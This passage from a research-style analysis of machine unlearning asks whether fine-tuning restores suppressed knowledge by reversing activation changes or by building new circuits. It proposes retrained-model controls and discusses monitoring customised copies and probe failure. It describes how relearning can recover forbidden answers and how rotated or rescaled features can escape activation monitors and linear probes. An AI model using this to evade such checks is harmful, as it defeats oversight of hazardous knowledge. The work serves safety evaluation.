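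For example, let h = (x₁, x₂) and let Q rotate the plane by 90 degrees, so the new activation is (−x₂, x₁). Its cosine similarity to the old activation is 0 for every input, but the network gives the same answers. CKA would still be 1, though it could also fall if Q stretched some directions more than others.

Braun and colleagues worked out every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task in this kind of network. If the hidden layer may also carry information that the task doesn't need, its activations can take almost any arrangement. In one demonstration, the hidden activations for the items in a classification task formed the outline of an elephant. The researchers also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The adjustment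 didn't change the network's predicted digit for any training image.

Two networks can also have the same hidden activations but compute different functions, because they may differ only in the output layer. So a model can lose a behaviour while its hidden activations stay intact.

Some networks have much less freedom. Suppose small random noise disturbs all the weights. With suitably scaled noise, Braun and colleagues show that the expected error grows with

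‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where the columns of X are the training inputs. Large activations amplify the noise in W₂, and large weights in W₂ amplify the noise in W₁. Solutions that minimise this sum have hidden activations that are fixed up to rotation and reflection, so every such network has the same table of dot products between inputs. Good performance on new data imposes no such limit, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs.

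These results show which solutions exist but not which ones training finds, because Braun and colleagues deliberately leave the learning algorithm out of their analysis. A relearned model also starts close to the original, so brief fine-tuning is unlikely to rotate a whole layer and adjust the next one to match. However, brief fine-tuning also does little to push the weights towards smaller values. Xu and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but with their setting and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, it would shrink the weights by at most 0.05% in 1,000 steps.

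#### Incomplete return with one neuron

Ordinary training allows the same freedom to a lesser degree. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron and output w₂·w₁·x, where both weights are 1, and unlearning halves w₁, which halves the output. During relearning, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂ and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁, so gradient descent with small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant at 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The output is fully restored when w₁w₂ = 1, which happens at w₁ ≈ 0.83 and w₂ ≈ 1.20.

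The hidden activation w₁x has moved only two thirds of the way back, and a larger output weight makes up for the rest. If unlearning had halved w₂ instead, relearning would have ended with w₁ ≈ 1.20, moving the hidden activation 20% away from its original value even though unlearning had not changed it. This network has only one possible route from input to output, so relearning can't have built a new circuit in either case. We should therefore expect activations to differ somewhat from their original values even after a simple repair.

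Unlearning can plausibly rescale features in this way. In Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder, the loss for the suppressed output y, whose correct value is t, is

(y − t)²/16 + y².

The loss, including the penalty, is lowest at y = t/17. With the encoder fixed, the best response to the penalty is therefore to divide a well-trained output by 17, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. Most of the trained networks reduced the output to zero instead. But where a feature survives at a fraction of its old size, a later layer could amplify its effect while the feature itself stays small.

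#### Checking for a changed form

Fitting a linear map from the relearned model's activations to the original's on retain-set text can test for rotation or rescaling, but a good fit alone is weak evidence. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on the kind of solution each network used, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. A layer that carries a lot of extra information can predict almost any other layer.

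The same conversion should therefore be fitted from a retrained model. If the relearned model's activations predict the original's forget-set activations much better than the retrained model's do, the relearned model probably carries the old features in a changed form. Patching the converted activations into the original model would show whether they still produce the answers.

### Where the recovered answers came from

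Even if the relearned model computes the answers differently, the circuit it uses may not be new. The original model may have had two routes to a fact and relied on only one. If unlearning disabled that route, a little training might strengthen the other. The relearned model would then depend on components that the original hadn't needed but that had contained the fact all along. To test for such a backup, researchers could switch off the main route in the original model, without any unlearning, and see whether the answers survive or return with very little training.

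The relearning data may also have taught the model the facts again from scratch. A newly taught model need not reproduce the old activations exactly, so in that case recovered behaviour without recovered activations would show only that the model can learn, not how it bypasses unlearning.

The RMU and PDU runs show how hard it is to tell from accuracy alone how much new teaching contributed, especially when an experiment relearns and tests on the same forget set. After relearning, RMU's retain-set accuracy was 87% of its original value, but its forget-set accuracy was only 58%. For PDU, the figures were 84% and 52%. Much of the recovery therefore seems to have been in general language ability. The rest could be surviving knowledge, new learning or both.

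### The retrained-model control

Adding a retrained model to the held-out relearning test can separate most of these explanations. As before, T is the part of the facts for fine-tuning and V the part for testing:

1. Fine-tune the unlearned model and the retrained model on T, with the same examples, order, learning rate and number of steps.
2. Do the same with the original model, to measure ordinary drift.
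3. At regular intervals, test each model on T and V, including questions to which the forgotten answers are wrong.
4. Record the activations on V at the same layers and token positions.
5. Repeat with several random seeds.

Let h_t be the retrained model's activation before this fine-tuning and h_s its activation afterwards. The part of the reversal fraction that new training doesn't explain is

⟨(h_r − h_u) − (h_s − h_t), h_o − h_u⟩ / ‖h_o − h_u‖².

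For example, suppose unlearning moved the activation by 10 units. Fine-tuning then moves the unlearned model's activation 7 units back and the retrained model's activation 2 units in the same direction. The ordinary reversal fraction is 7/10 = 0.7, and the extra return is (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5.

The subtraction assumes that the new data affect both models in the same way. Lee and colleagues assume something similar about scores when they treat the retrained model's change as the expected one. The experiment described here would mostly apply their comparison to activations on held-out facts.

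The table gives the results that would favour each explanation. "Faster" and "similar" compare how quickly the relearned and retrained models learn the facts in T.

| Speed on T | Held-out facts in V | Activations on V | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Return only in the relearned model | Extra return towards the original | Reversal |
| Faster or similar | Return only in the relearned model | Clearly displaced, with no extra return | New route to surviving information, or old features in a changed form |
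| Similar | Return in neither model | Similar movement in both | Content taught afresh |
| Similar | Become answerable in both models | Any pattern | Facts that weren't independent, or practice with the test format |
| Faster | Return in neither model | Extra return towards the original | General repair, with the facts in V either erased or still hidden |

Held-out recovery is the most informative result about whether knowledge survived. The comparison can be clear, as it was when retrained classifiers failed to regain forgotten pictures from retain data. Activations then help determine how the model reached the surviving knowledge. Distinguishing a new route from old features in a changed form still requires patching with converted activations and switching components off.

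The retrained model is an imperfect control because it lacks the general damage that unlearning often causes. An unlearned model with broken language ability might improve rapidly on any text as fine-tuning repairs that damage. Applying the same unlearning procedure to the retrained model before fine-tuning would make the comparison fairer. The retrained model never learned the forget set, so any improvement during fine-tuning would come from restored general ability or new learning.

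Because retraining takes so much compute, the full experiment is practical mainly with facts introduced by fine-tuning, as in TOFU. This also makes activations easier to compare, since the original and retrained models can start from the same pretrained weights and their neurons still correspond. But if models store such facts more superficially than those learned in pretraining, as Deeb and Roger suspect, a result on TOFU may not carry over to hazardous biology.

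### If relearning reverses the displacement

A reversal together with the return of held-out facts would mean that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. A developer could then use the distance from the original model as a warning. Xu and colleagues found that this distance, measured before any relearning, separated the gradient ascent runs on Yi-6B that later recovered from those that did not. Its 95% confidence interval was 60 to 206 at the highest learning rate, where the models did not recover, and 1.7 to 21.4 at 5 × 10⁻⁶, where they did. Accuracy after unlearning was a much poorer guide, because it had collapsed in both cases.

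Developers would have to calibrate the warning for each model. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B recovered to 77.0% accuracy from a distance of 40.4, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered to only 0.2% from a smaller distance of 33.9. Xu and colleagues limit their claim about prediction to a fixed relearning budget and data source. A large distance also doesn't prove that unlearning succeeded, since a collapsed model has one too. A small distance combined with lost answers is a more useful sign, because it suggests a small repair may be enough to restore them.

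Reversal would also make models easier to monitor after release. A company that lets customers fine-tune an unlearned model could store the original model's activations on some forget-set prompts. If a customised copy's activations moved back towards the stored ones, the company could investigate before anyone asked the copy a dangerous question.

### If relearning builds a new circuit

Finding a new circuit would not show whether unlearning had erased the old knowledge, because the circuit might use either facts that survived unlearning or facts from the relearning data. A developer who saw displaced activations could therefore be wrong to conclude that the old knowledge was gone.

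Monitoring would become harder, because a copy could answer forbidden questions without moving back towards the original activations. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect information such as a question's topic from a model's activations, would be unreliable for the same reason. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on a network's initial hidden layer, then let the weights drift among solutions that kept the network's output the same, and the decoder's error rose rapidly. In the 90-degree rotation example, a probe that reads x₁ from the first coordinate would get −x₂ instead.

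This failure doesn't require a new circuit, since rotated or rescaled features would cause it too. Fitting a new probe doesn't always solve the problem either. Samanta and colleagues trained their suppressed autoencoders on the other features, with the suppressed feature B set to zero, so the weights that carry B into the hidden layer didn't change. The AUROC of a linear probe for B still fell from 0.867 to 0.702, probably because the features around B had moved. A more flexible decision-tree probe reached 0.927, almost as high as before suppression.

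A safety team that relied on the linear probe would have underestimated how much knowledge remained. But a flexible probe may learn to infer the answer from clues that a retrained model also contains. Researchers testing for residual knowledge therefore need to refit their probes to each relearned model and compare the results with those from equally flexible probes on a retrained one.

### The cost of recovery

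Whether relearning restores the old circuits or builds new ones doesn't determine how much data, computation or access someone needs to recover the answers. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of relearning data, reaching a similar accuracy and distance from the original model took about ten times as much unrelated text as forget-set text. Both recoveries look like a return towards the original, but only the forget-set route requires a sample of the forgotten material.

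A new circuit could also take little training to build if it only had to connect surviving features to the output, and a reversal could take a lot if the damaged directions received very weak gradients. The relevant measurement for deciding whether to release a model's weights is therefore held-out accuracy as a function of examples and training steps, under the most effective attack testers can find.
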